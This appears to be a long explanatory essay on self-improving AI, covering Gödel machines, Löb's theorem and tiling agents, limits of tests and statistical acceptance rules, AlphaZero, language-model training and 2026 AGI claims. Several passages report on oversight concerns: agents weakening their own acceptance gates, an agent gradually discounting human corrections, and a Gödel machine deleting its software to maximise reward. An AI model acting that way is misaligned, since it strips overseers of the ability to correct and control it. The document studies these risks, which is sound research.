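Tierra tested each change by running the changed program, and a program with a bad mutation left few descendants or none. That works for a large population, but a program with only one copy can't survive a fatal mistake. *Gödel Machines*, by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), instead describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is worth making. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

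### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

The machine starts with two programs that take turns on the processor. The first is a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The second is a proof searcher. It works from a list of axioms, statements that the machine takes to be true. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, they describe:

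- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory
- the machine's own starting code
- how the environment may respond to what the machine does, with probabilities where the response is uncertain
- the utility function, which is the quantity the machine should maximise, typically the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life.

Suppose the machine controls a warehouse robot that earns one point for each parcel it delivers. A rewrite would then go as follows:

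1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program, for example a patch that makes the robot's route planner twice as fast.
2. It tries to build a proof about the patch. It can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording what it reads in the machine's memory, so no invalid step can get in.
3. A checking routine looks at the last line of the proof. It is looking for a "target theorem", which states that switching to the patch at a certain time t gives a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
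4. If it finds one and time t has not yet passed, the machine runs the patch. The patch can overwrite the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher itself, but not the hardware or its clock.

The machine only has to prove which option is better, not by how much. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. An agent can prove that it should leave now without working out the best route, which it can do on the way.

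### What "optimal" means here

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem covers any utility function that can be written formally. If the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different one. He calls such rewrites "globally optimal".

The option of not switching includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. Suppose a patch would let the robot deliver 100 extra parcels over its life but would also delete the proof searcher. If the robot searched for another day instead, it would lose 10 parcels of work but find a patch that adds 130. Waiting would therefore gain 120 parcels, more than the first patch would, so the target theorem for the first patch is false. If the first patch left the searcher in place, the robot could install it today and the better one tomorrow, so it would have no reason to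 wait.

"Optimal" is relative to the utility function, the axioms, the available time and memory, and the proof searcher that the machine started with. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find an improvement, and a different searcher might have found a much better one. The theorem also follows almost directly from the design, since the machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that doing so is better than waiting.

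In practice the axioms also need to be true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. If an axiom gives the robot's battery life as ten hours and the battery lasts only six, the machine can produce a valid proof and still run out of power before it finishes its work.

The machine can change its utility function only if the change is better according to the old one. This stops it from adopting a bogus function that gives enormous rewards for nothing, but it doesn't help if the original function was badly chosen. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the highest reward comes from repeating one pleasurable action forever as fast as possible. A Gödel machine there might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, after proving that this was better according to its utility function.

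### Why nobody has built a full version

One obstacle is the time it takes to find proofs. Schmidhuber's searcher tests short programs that write proofs, and gives each program a share of the time equal to the probability of producing it by picking instructions at random. In a language with 32 instructions, a program 20 instructions long has a probability of 1 in 32²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, so the search takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running that program directly. A data centre that performs 10²¹ operations per second would need about 40 years for each step the program takes. Schmidhuber proves that the search is as fast as possible apart from a constant factor, but here that factor is about 10³⁰. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof that justifies the change.

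This obstacle is much smaller than it was in 2003. A Gödel machine can start with any proof searcher, and AI systems have become far better at finding proofs.

Supplying true axioms about the world is much harder. Schmidhuber shows how to write an axiom for a 64-bit counter that goes up by one at each step, and a whole processor can be described in the same way. For the environment, he suggests assuming that it comes from some broad class, such as all environments a computer could simulate, with quickly computed ones more likely. A machine can reason from that assumption, but if the assumption is wrong, what the machine proves may be wrong too. Nobody knows how to write axioms from which a machine could prove that a particular change to a language model's weights will make the model better at repairing software.

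Some real improvements also have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If one of those statements is that a rewrite would be useful, the machine can't adopt the rewrite. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any system that accepts only proven improvements misses infinitely many real ones. The paper uses a simple score, which is 1 if a program eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. To prove that a new program is better than an old one, the machine has to prove that the old one scores 0. But the old program may run forever, and no fixed set of axioms can prove this for every program that does.

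Schmidhuber replies that people can't prove these improvements either, and that a machine with a limited life only has to deal with a limited number of events. This is a fair answer if the improvements the machine misses are obscure, but a result from 1955 suggests that they include some of the most valuable rewrites.

### Löb's theorem and the problem of trusting a successor

A machine built to improve itself indefinitely will at some point try to improve its own reasoning. Even doubling the speed of the proof searcher, which Schmidhuber gives as a possibly easy case, raises a difficulty. A faster searcher is an improvement only if the rewrites it later approves are good. The machine can prove that all of them will come with proofs, but to conclude that they are good, it also seems to need the principle that whatever its axioms prove is true.

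*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states the problem in terms of trust, where one proof system trusts another about a claim C if the first can prove "if the other system proves C, then C is true". The logician Martin Löb proved that a system can trust itself about C only if it can already prove C.

Let C be "the robot will never hit anyone", and let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then C is true". Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence that refers to itself in this way.

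1. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L has a proof. Together with L itself, this gives C. The system can go through this reasoning too, so it proves "if L has a proof, then C has a proof".
2. Now add self-trust: "if C has a proof, then C is true". Joining the two statements gives "if L has a proof, then C is true", which is exactly L.
3. The system has now proved L. It can check that proof, so it also proves "L has a proof", and from the two it gets C.

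These steps don't depend on what robots do, so the same argument works if C is "0 = 1". A system that assumes its own proofs are reliable for every claim can therefore prove anything, which makes its proofs worthless.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying AI in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which will approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose a parent agent considers building a child that uses the same axioms and acts only when it has proved an action safe. The parent can prove that every action the child takes will have a safety proof, but because of Löb's theorem, it cannot conclude that those actions will be safe.

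The parent could avoid this problem by predicting each of the child's actions and proving it safe in advance. But then it would have to do all the child's thinking itself, and there would be little point in building a cleverer child. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, calls reasoning about a successor whose exact decisions one can't predict "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents it as one part of ensuring that an intelligence explosion turns out well for people.

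In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and time, so the problem is probably not confined to idealised reasoners with unlimited time.

### Partial answers to Löb's theorem

The simplest solution is to give each parent one more axiom than its child, stating that the child's axioms never prove anything false. The parent can then rely on the child's proofs without assuming that its own axioms are sound. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and a parent with three spare axioms can produce only three generations of descendants.

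*Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, compares constructions that avoid this decline. In Herreshoff's "waterfall", an infinite series of equally strong systems each trust the next. The systems in the first version had to believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction. That version was also subject to the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that has to press a button at some point trusts its future self to do so, and can therefore keep putting it off and never press it. A later version solved the paradox, but a waterfall agent still has to keep changing into its successor, because it can't trust an exact copy of itself.

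Another construction, model polymorphism, adds a number k whose value the agent cannot work out. As long as k is above zero, the agent can trust its successor's proofs, and the successor reasons with k reduced by one. Seen from outside the system, k can be as large as we like, so the chain of successors can be as long as needed. This construction also avoids the procrastination paradox, but the agent trusts a copy of itself only about later decisions. If it saw a copy solve the problem it was facing, it could not simply adopt the copy's answer.

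Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, moved from theory towards software by adding a rule of the form "if this is provable, then it is true" to HOL4, a program for checking proofs. To justify the rule, they had to assume there is a "large cardinal", an infinity so big that standard mathematics can't prove it exists. Extending the rule to support model polymorphism took an infinite series of such assumptions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that they also met difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious, mainly because HOL lets one definition apply to many types of object.

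Other researchers have changed the logic or limited what the agent may do. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a separate notion of "assertible" statements and suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that most standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reflect on themselves, and offers two replacements that remain consistent.

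Giving up certainty may be more practical. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that makes estimates and revises them when it meets a better argument. If such a reasoner learned that a good argument for a claim exists, it could count that as evidence for the claim, and Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps. But probabilities don't remove every problem. *Vingean Reflection* reports that an earlier proposal by Paul Christiano, which lets a system assign probabilities to its own beliefs, runs into a version of the procrastination paradox.

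Real systems can probably achieve only approximate trust in a successor, because they have no exact axioms about the world. They would then need other evidence about the successor, and tests are the obvious source.

### What a test can miss

Coding agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine drop the requirement for a proof and evaluate their changes on benchmarks instead. This makes self-modification practical, but a test covers only the cases tried and the time allowed.

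Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. For any such check, one can write a program that runs the check on itself, then outputs the wrong answer if the check accepts it and the right answer if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. Adding random choices to the check doesn't help. Hiding its code doesn't help either, because the program that defeats it exists even if nobody can find it. The proof doesn't apply to a check that consults a person. It also covers only the worst case, so a check could still work well on the changes an agent is likely to make.

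A time limit prevents this trick because the check has to run each candidate for up to the full limit, so a candidate that contains the whole check can't finish in time. But Moser and colleagues found that time limits create another problem, even when no program is designed to defeat the check.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and an agent can solve all of them, but takes slightly longer than the time limit on each, so it scores 0. After its first update, it solves one task within the limit, can no longer solve another at all, and is as slow as before on the other eight. The score rises to 1, but the agent can now solve only nine tasks. After five such updates, the score is 5 and the agent can solve only five tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the tests from time to time with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

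### When learning survives self-modification

Tests also rely on a limited number of examples, and an agent that keeps changing itself to do better on the same examples may fit quirks that new cases don't share. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask how far an agent can change before its data no longer guarantee anything about its performance on new cases.

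Their answer depends on capacity, which they measure by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules "answer yes above some threshold" can label a single point yes or no, but it can't label the lower of two points yes and the higher one no, so its capacity is 1. If a family can fit any labels, a good fit is no evidence of a real pattern.

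Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves a learning guarantee that holds for every possible source of data if and only if the agent's whole reachable family has bounded capacity. The reachable family is the set of all predictors the agent could reach by following its own rule for accepting changes.

If the capacity is bounded, then with enough examples the error on the data is close to the true error for every predictor in the family at once, so it doesn't matter which one the agent ends up with. If the capacity is unbounded, there are 2,000 points that the family can label in every possible way. After the agent sees the labels of 1,000 of them, the other 1,000 could still have any combination of labels. No number of examples is enough, because there is always a larger set of points that causes the same problem.

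A limit on the agent's capacity has to cover every predictor the agent can reach by modifying itself, not just the one it holds at each moment. An agent with a single fixed predictor has a capacity of 0, but if it can swap that predictor for any of an unlimited number of others, it may be able to fit anything. The underlying mathematics is standard learning theory, and the new step is to apply it to everything the agent can reach.

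Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that classifies numbers between −1 and 1 by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can label d + 1 points in any way, but it can't alternate between positive and negative on d + 2 points because it changes sign at most d times. Its capacity is therefore d + 1. The agent may raise the degree by one whenever this improves its results on the data.

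With 1,000 examples, a rough margin for the gap between measured and true error is √((d + 1)/1000), leaving out constants and the required level of confidence. The measured errors in this table are invented to show the effect:

| Degree | Capacity | Measured error | Rough margin | True error guaranteed below about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 15% | 0.10 | 25% |
| 99 | 100 | 6% | 0.32 | 38% |
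| 999 | 1,000 | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |

Between degree 9 and degree 99 the agent makes 90 changes, and each lowers the measured error by a tenth of a percentage point on average. Each change looks like a small gain, but the guarantee gets much weaker. To get back to a margin of 0.1 at degree 99, the agent would need 10,000 examples. At degree 999 the polynomial can fit any labels on the original 1,000 examples, so a perfect score on them is no evidence that it will be accurate on new ones.

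A change to the training method wouldn't have this effect. If the agent adjusted the polynomial's coefficients differently but kept the same degree, the capacity wouldn't change.

The true error may well have fallen along with the measured error, since a system can still do well on new cases without a guarantee that it will. Large neural networks often do so even though their capacity is far too high for worst-case guarantees of this kind, and Wang and colleagues accept this.

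Their proof that an agent could increase its capacity forever also relies on strong assumptions. The agent must always have another change available that adds capacity without worsening its fit to the data, and its utility must include a bonus for capacity itself. Most real agents have no such bonus, although they can still increase their capacity while pursuing a better fit. Real computers also have finite memory, which limits capacity. A one-gigabyte program has 8 billion bits, so the set of all yes-or-no classifiers of that size has a capacity of at most 8 billion. That limit is too high to be useful to an agent with 1,000 examples, so the important quantity in practice is capacity relative to the amount of data.

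### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent should accept a change only if it passes two gates:

1. **Validation margin.** On a separate set of examples that played no part in training, the new version's error must be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the margin for chance on those examples, and τ is the smallest true improvement worth having.
2. **Capacity cap.** The new version must belong to a family with a capacity of at most K, chosen before anyone looks at the validation examples.

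Suppose K is 10 and there are 100,000 validation examples, so that ε is roughly √(10/100,000), or 1 percentage point. Let τ be half a point. If the old version's measured error is 20%, the new version's must be 17.5% or less. In the worst case, the old version's true error is 19% and the new one's is 18.5%, which is still an improvement of half a point. The agent can reuse the same validation examples because ε covers every predictor in the family at once. With high probability, every change it accepts is a real improvement.

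The rule is very cautious when data are scarce. With 1,000 validation examples, ε is 10 percentage points, so a new version has to beat the old one by 20.5 points. An agent with a 20% error rate could never pass, even if its error fell to zero. Like the Gödel machine, the rule would reject many real improvements to avoid accepting a bad one.

The guarantee also assumes that all the examples are independent draws from a source that never changes. Self-modification can itself break this assumption, since a robot that alters its route will meet different obstacles, and a coding agent that gets better may receive harder jobs. Wang and colleagues say that such cases would need other mathematical tools.

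It is also unclear how to apply the cap to a modern agent. The capacity of a polynomial is easy to calculate, but nobody has a good way to calculate it for an agent that can change its tools, memory and control code together. Two changes that are harmless separately may greatly enlarge the reachable family when combined. An upper limit that is certain to be valid may be so far above the true capacity that the agent has to reject almost every change.

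Finally, the agent must not be able to weaken the gates. Lenat had the same problem with EURISKO and made part of its code impossible for the program to modify. Wang and colleagues suggest either protecting the gates in the same way or requiring that every change to them preserve the capacity cap. They acknowledge that the second option leads to a regress, since whatever enforces the requirement must also be protected.

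The same researchers have since argued that a high score isn't enough even when it is accurate. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. If it gradually gives corrections less weight, it can keep getting better at its tasks while people lose the ability to change what it does. The researchers therefore want tests of a self-modifying agent to include measuring how much it still learns from a fixed set of corrections.

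## How AlphaZero and language models grew from random weights

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, changed its own weights 700,000 times without first proving or testing that any of the changes would help. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, switched to a new version only after that version had won 55% of its games against the old one. Even without this check, AlphaZero was playing better than the champion chess program of the day within four hours of training.

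Like AlphaZero, a large language model starts with random weights that encode no skill. It improves by the same basic method as the thermostat, making small corrections after measured errors. Yet AlphaZero learned only board games, while language models write software and prove theorems. This difference is evidence about where general ability comes from.

### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

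Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes in a board position and outputs two things. One is a probability for each legal move. The other is a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training repeats the following loop:

1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has rarely tried.
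2. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. The program uses these to pick its move, and it plays both sides in this way.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. The learning rule adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move towards π and its value moves towards z. The next games use the new weights.

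Suppose there are three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search looks further ahead, finds that the second move is stronger, and spends 600 of its 800 simulations on it, 160 on the first move and 40 on the third. So π is 20%, 75% and 5%. The error is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where p stands for the network's probabilities (the full formula adds a small penalty for large weights). If v was 0.1 and the program went on to win, the first part is 0.9² = 0.81. The second part is 1.12, and the lowest it could be is 0.69, when the network's probabilities match the search exactly. The correction therefore makes the network more likely to suggest the second move at a glance next time. The next search then starts from better suggestions and can find something better still.

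This only works if the search plays better than the network alone. Looking ahead helps even when the network is poor, because some simulations reach the end of the game, where the rules give the true result. At the start of training, these endings are about the only reliable information the program has. Once the network recognises positions one move from checkmate, a search that begins a few moves earlier can use this, and the network learns to judge progressively earlier positions. Silver and colleagues add that the search averages many of the network's estimates, so the errors in those estimates tend to cancel out.

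Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report the final matches, which the table combines with the training figures from 2017.

| | Chess | Shogi (Japanese chess) | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time, 2017 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Games against itself, 2017 | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Final match, 2018 | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo | Won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

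The version of AlphaZero that played the final Go match trained for longer, about 13 days. AlphaZero gained a huge amount of experience in a short time because it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. It played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

Arthur Samuel wanted his checkers program to come up with its own features, but it could only reweight the ones he had written. AlphaZero learned its own. Nobody told it that a safe king or a good pawn structure matters, but it came to play as if they did. It examined only about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, because its network was much better at picking out the moves worth examining.

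### Why AlphaZero stayed within board games

*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a game program could be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm but not of any single trained network, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate one from scratch for each game. The chess network chooses from 4,672 possible moves on an eight-by-eight board, so it can't take a Go board as input.

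AlphaZero's designers supplied more than the learning rule. They gave it perfect knowledge of how each move changes the board and structured its inputs and outputs to match the grid and the pieces. They also set a maximum game length and adjusted random exploration to the usual number of legal moves.

The search depends on having exact rules. A program can simulate 800 continuations of a chess game because the rules determine what the board will look like after every move, but nobody can write equally exact rules for what happens if a robot pulls on a stuck drawer or a company raises its prices. Most real tasks lack such rules, and they also lack the undisputed result that a chess game ends with.

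Because AlphaZero played against itself, its opponent improved at the same rate as it did. Tierra's hosts and parasites had briefly challenged each other in a similar way. But however strong the opponent became, the game was still chess, and nothing in it rewarded learning to read. In their 2018 article, Silver and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems highly skilled at one task often failed when the task changed slightly.

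### How a language model learns from text

A language model treats text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". After the first five words, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 2%. The error is −log(0.02), or about 3.9, and the learning rule adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more likely. If its probability rises to 10%, the error falls to 2.3. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

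AlphaZero uses the same measure of error for its moves as a language model does for text, but its network learns to match its own search rather than what a person wrote next.

Predicting the next token can teach many skills because the text is so varied. A model that can multiply will better predict what follows "17 × 6 =", and a model that has kept track of the clues in a detective story will make a better guess at the murderer's name near the end. Nobody has to label these as arithmetic or reasoning tasks, because the next token in the text is always the answer.

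A model that has only had this training continues a text rather than helping the person who wrote it, so companies train it further. They often start with examples of good answers for it to imitate. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In that method, the model gets only the task and has to work out the steps itself.

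Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two reach the right answer. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the program subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' spread (their standard deviation, here 0.43). The correct attempts then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The learning rule makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

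This training can lead a model to solutions that no person showed it. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. The method is also much harder to apply to writing a letter of condolence than to solving an equation, because no program can check whether the letter is right.

### How a frozen model can still learn

If someone types "3 → 7, 5 → 11, 10 → 21, 4 →" into a language model, it will probably answer 9, having picked up the rule "double it and add one" from the three examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it happens without any change to the model's weights. It lets a frozen model take on tasks that nobody trained it for, but it isn't self-modification, because what the model learns is lost when the conversation ends. The ability to learn this way developed during training, without a programmer writing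 it.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces a simple form of this ability to pairs of attention heads that together continue a pattern. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. If the made-up name "Zorvex Prime" appears early in a story, the first head records at "Prime" that "Zorvex" came just before it. When "Zorvex" turns up again, the second head, called an induction head, uses that record to find "Prime" and makes it the likely next word. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

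According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction heads appeared suddenly in the models in that study. Early in training, the models predicted tokens by how common they were, and their predictions didn't improve when the same pair of tokens had appeared earlier. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply.

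To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the researchers also changed the network's design to give each token direct access to information about the one before it. Single-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads because the two heads have to sit in different layers, then developed in-context learning. Deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning, at least in small models.

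Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing is predictable. It depends on B, the number of passages the model processes before each update, and C, the number of tokens in each passage:

tokens needed ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads will form after about 46 million tokens with 16 passages per update, and after about 410 million with 512. The larger batches use more text but need fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

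A model learns to look back at earlier tokens only if doing so often helps it predict its training text. Induction heads did not form when passages were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of passages contained a pair of tokens that occurred more than once.

Induction heads are probably only part of the explanation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled different heads in 12 models and found that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on another type, the function vector head, especially in larger models. These heads encode what the task is, such as "give the opposite", rather than copying a token. Many of them started out as induction heads earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism makes the more complex one easier to learn. If so, induction heads played a similar part to the simple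 logic functions that Avida's programs needed before they could evolve EQU.

### How broad the systems of late 2026 are

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

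The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name. This is fast progress on work that nobody designed as a test for AI. But the best model still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. The index also leaves out physical work and jobs that require talking to people.

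Some of the failures are hard to spot without professional software. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the building, although the 3D model it was supposed to show was flawed. AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that human evaluators did. A system that improves itself by grading its own work may therefore be worst at noticing the mistakes it is most likely to make.

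AI has gone further in mathematics. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* lists a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of expert-level mathematical reasoning. The problems on such a test already have known answers, but in October 2026 AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been an open problem.

Models have also become much better at learning unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games that come without instructions. By November, models from three companies had scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Smaller models are often far behind. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games.

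ARC Prize describes how GPT-6 Astra played a maze game with guards when it could write and run its own code during play. It first wrote a program to find its way, then one for combat and one to predict where the patrols would go. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Dennett's Popperian creatures try out actions in an internal model before taking them, and Astra was building such a model of a world it had just encountered.

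AI models have improved much faster at learning games than at freelance work. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.43% to 99.9%, but its score on the Remote Labor Index rose only from 6.3% to 20.8%. A player quickly learns whether a move in a game worked, while a freelancer may have to judge whether a ring looks elegant with no feedback until the client sees it.

### Is GPT-6 Astra generally intelligent?

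OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Brockman believed the model qualified as AGI, although days earlier the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus objects that Huang offered no definition or evidence. Marcus thinks Astra meets only one or two of the ten points in his own definition.

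Much of the dispute has been about the ARC-AGI-3 score. Live Science reports that critics object that Astra came close to a perfect score only with the scaffold that preserved its reasoning between moves, not with the standard one. The standard scaffold is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. But the higher score seems more relevant to whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because a person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. At its low effort setting, the model scored 17.5% with the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the one that preserved its reasoning, so most of its failures with the standard scaffold were probably failures of memory.

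Critics also questioned how much Astra improved on earlier models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its general reasoning index, the same score as its predecessor, and it did worse than that model at customer support and some scientific programming. OpenAI changed several published scores after the launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. These are good reasons to doubt that Astra was a major advance in every area, but a model can be general without beating its predecessor at everything.

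OpenAI's own definition of AGI is a stronger objection. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes the company's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra fell short of the professional on nearly four-fifths of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and including physical work would presumably lower its success rate further. Neither Astra nor Fable 5.2 is AGI by this definition.

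ARC Prize defines AGI differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra was more efficient than people in the games, but the games cover only a small range of skills. In The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop says "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Astra also keeps nothing from a game it has mastered unless the scaffold saves its notes.

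### Did the generality come from the learning rule or from people?

One explanation of these abilities is that a simple learning rule becomes general with enough computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expresses part of this idea when he says in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* that AI is "grown, more than designed". Induction heads fit this description well, since researchers didn't design them but found them in trained models.

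AlphaZero is a problem for the strong version of this claim. It also started from random weights, corrected them with the same kind of rule and trained on an enormous number of examples, but each trained network became superhuman at only one game. These networks were far smaller than a modern language model, so the comparison isn't perfect. But a larger network would still have trained only on board positions, and it is hard to see how it could have learned French from them.

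The other explanation is that language models got their generality from human writing. People had already written down what they knew about medicine, law, carpentry and many other subjects, and the learning rule compressed that text into weights. People also designed the networks, chose the data and wrote most of the later training tasks, although AI companies now hand a growing share of this work to AI.

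This explains the breadth of language models better than it explains their new discoveries, because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written yet. It also doesn't fully explain in-context learning. Aoyama and colleagues found that training on artificial sequences of tokens could produce induction heads too, as long as pairs of tokens recurred often and reliably enough. So the simplest form of in-context learning requires data with a certain structure, but people don't need to have written that data.

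Absolute Zero goes further by removing human-written tasks from the reinforcement stage. Zhao and colleagues had one model both invent programming problems and solve them. Given a short program that doubles a number and adds one, the model might have to work out what it returns for 4 or find an input that makes it return 9. It might also have to write the program from a few example inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answer.

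The reward for inventing a problem depends on how often the model can solve it, which discourages problems that are too easy or impossible. If the model succeeds in two of eight attempts, the reward is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If it succeeds every time or never, the reward is zero. The reward is therefore highest for problems the model can only just solve, so the problems get harder as it improves, much as AlphaZero's opponent did.

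Zhao and colleagues gave the system a single starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. The average score of a 7-billion-weight coding model on mathematics tests then rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model had practised only on programming problems. Its combined average for mathematics and coding was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on problems people had selected.

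However, the "zero" refers only to this last stage. The model had already been trained on vast amounts of human text and code, and the results depended heavily on that earlier training. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and by 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model from another family, gained only 3.2 points, less than it gained from training on human-selected problems. People also chose the three types of problem, the reward formula and Python as the checker.

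Starting this process from random weights would be much harder than it was for AlphaZero. A random chess player still makes legal moves, because the program rules out the others, and it can learn from the games it happens to win. A random language model would produce strings like "q)7 the==", which would almost never be valid Python, so it would hardly ever earn a reward to learn from. Training on human text first gets the model past this stage.

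David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, think human data will matter less. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't surpass them, and that useful new text is running out. They want agents to learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. A fitness assistant, for example, could earn rewards based on its user's heart rate and sleep. They also cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs from human mathematicians and generated 100 million more.

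The mathematical results of 2026 support their view that a system can go well beyond what it learned from people. But AlphaProof also started with human proofs, and its rewards came from a proof checker that people had built. A fitness assistant's rewards would be much less reliable, since a low heart rate can be a sign of illness as well as health.

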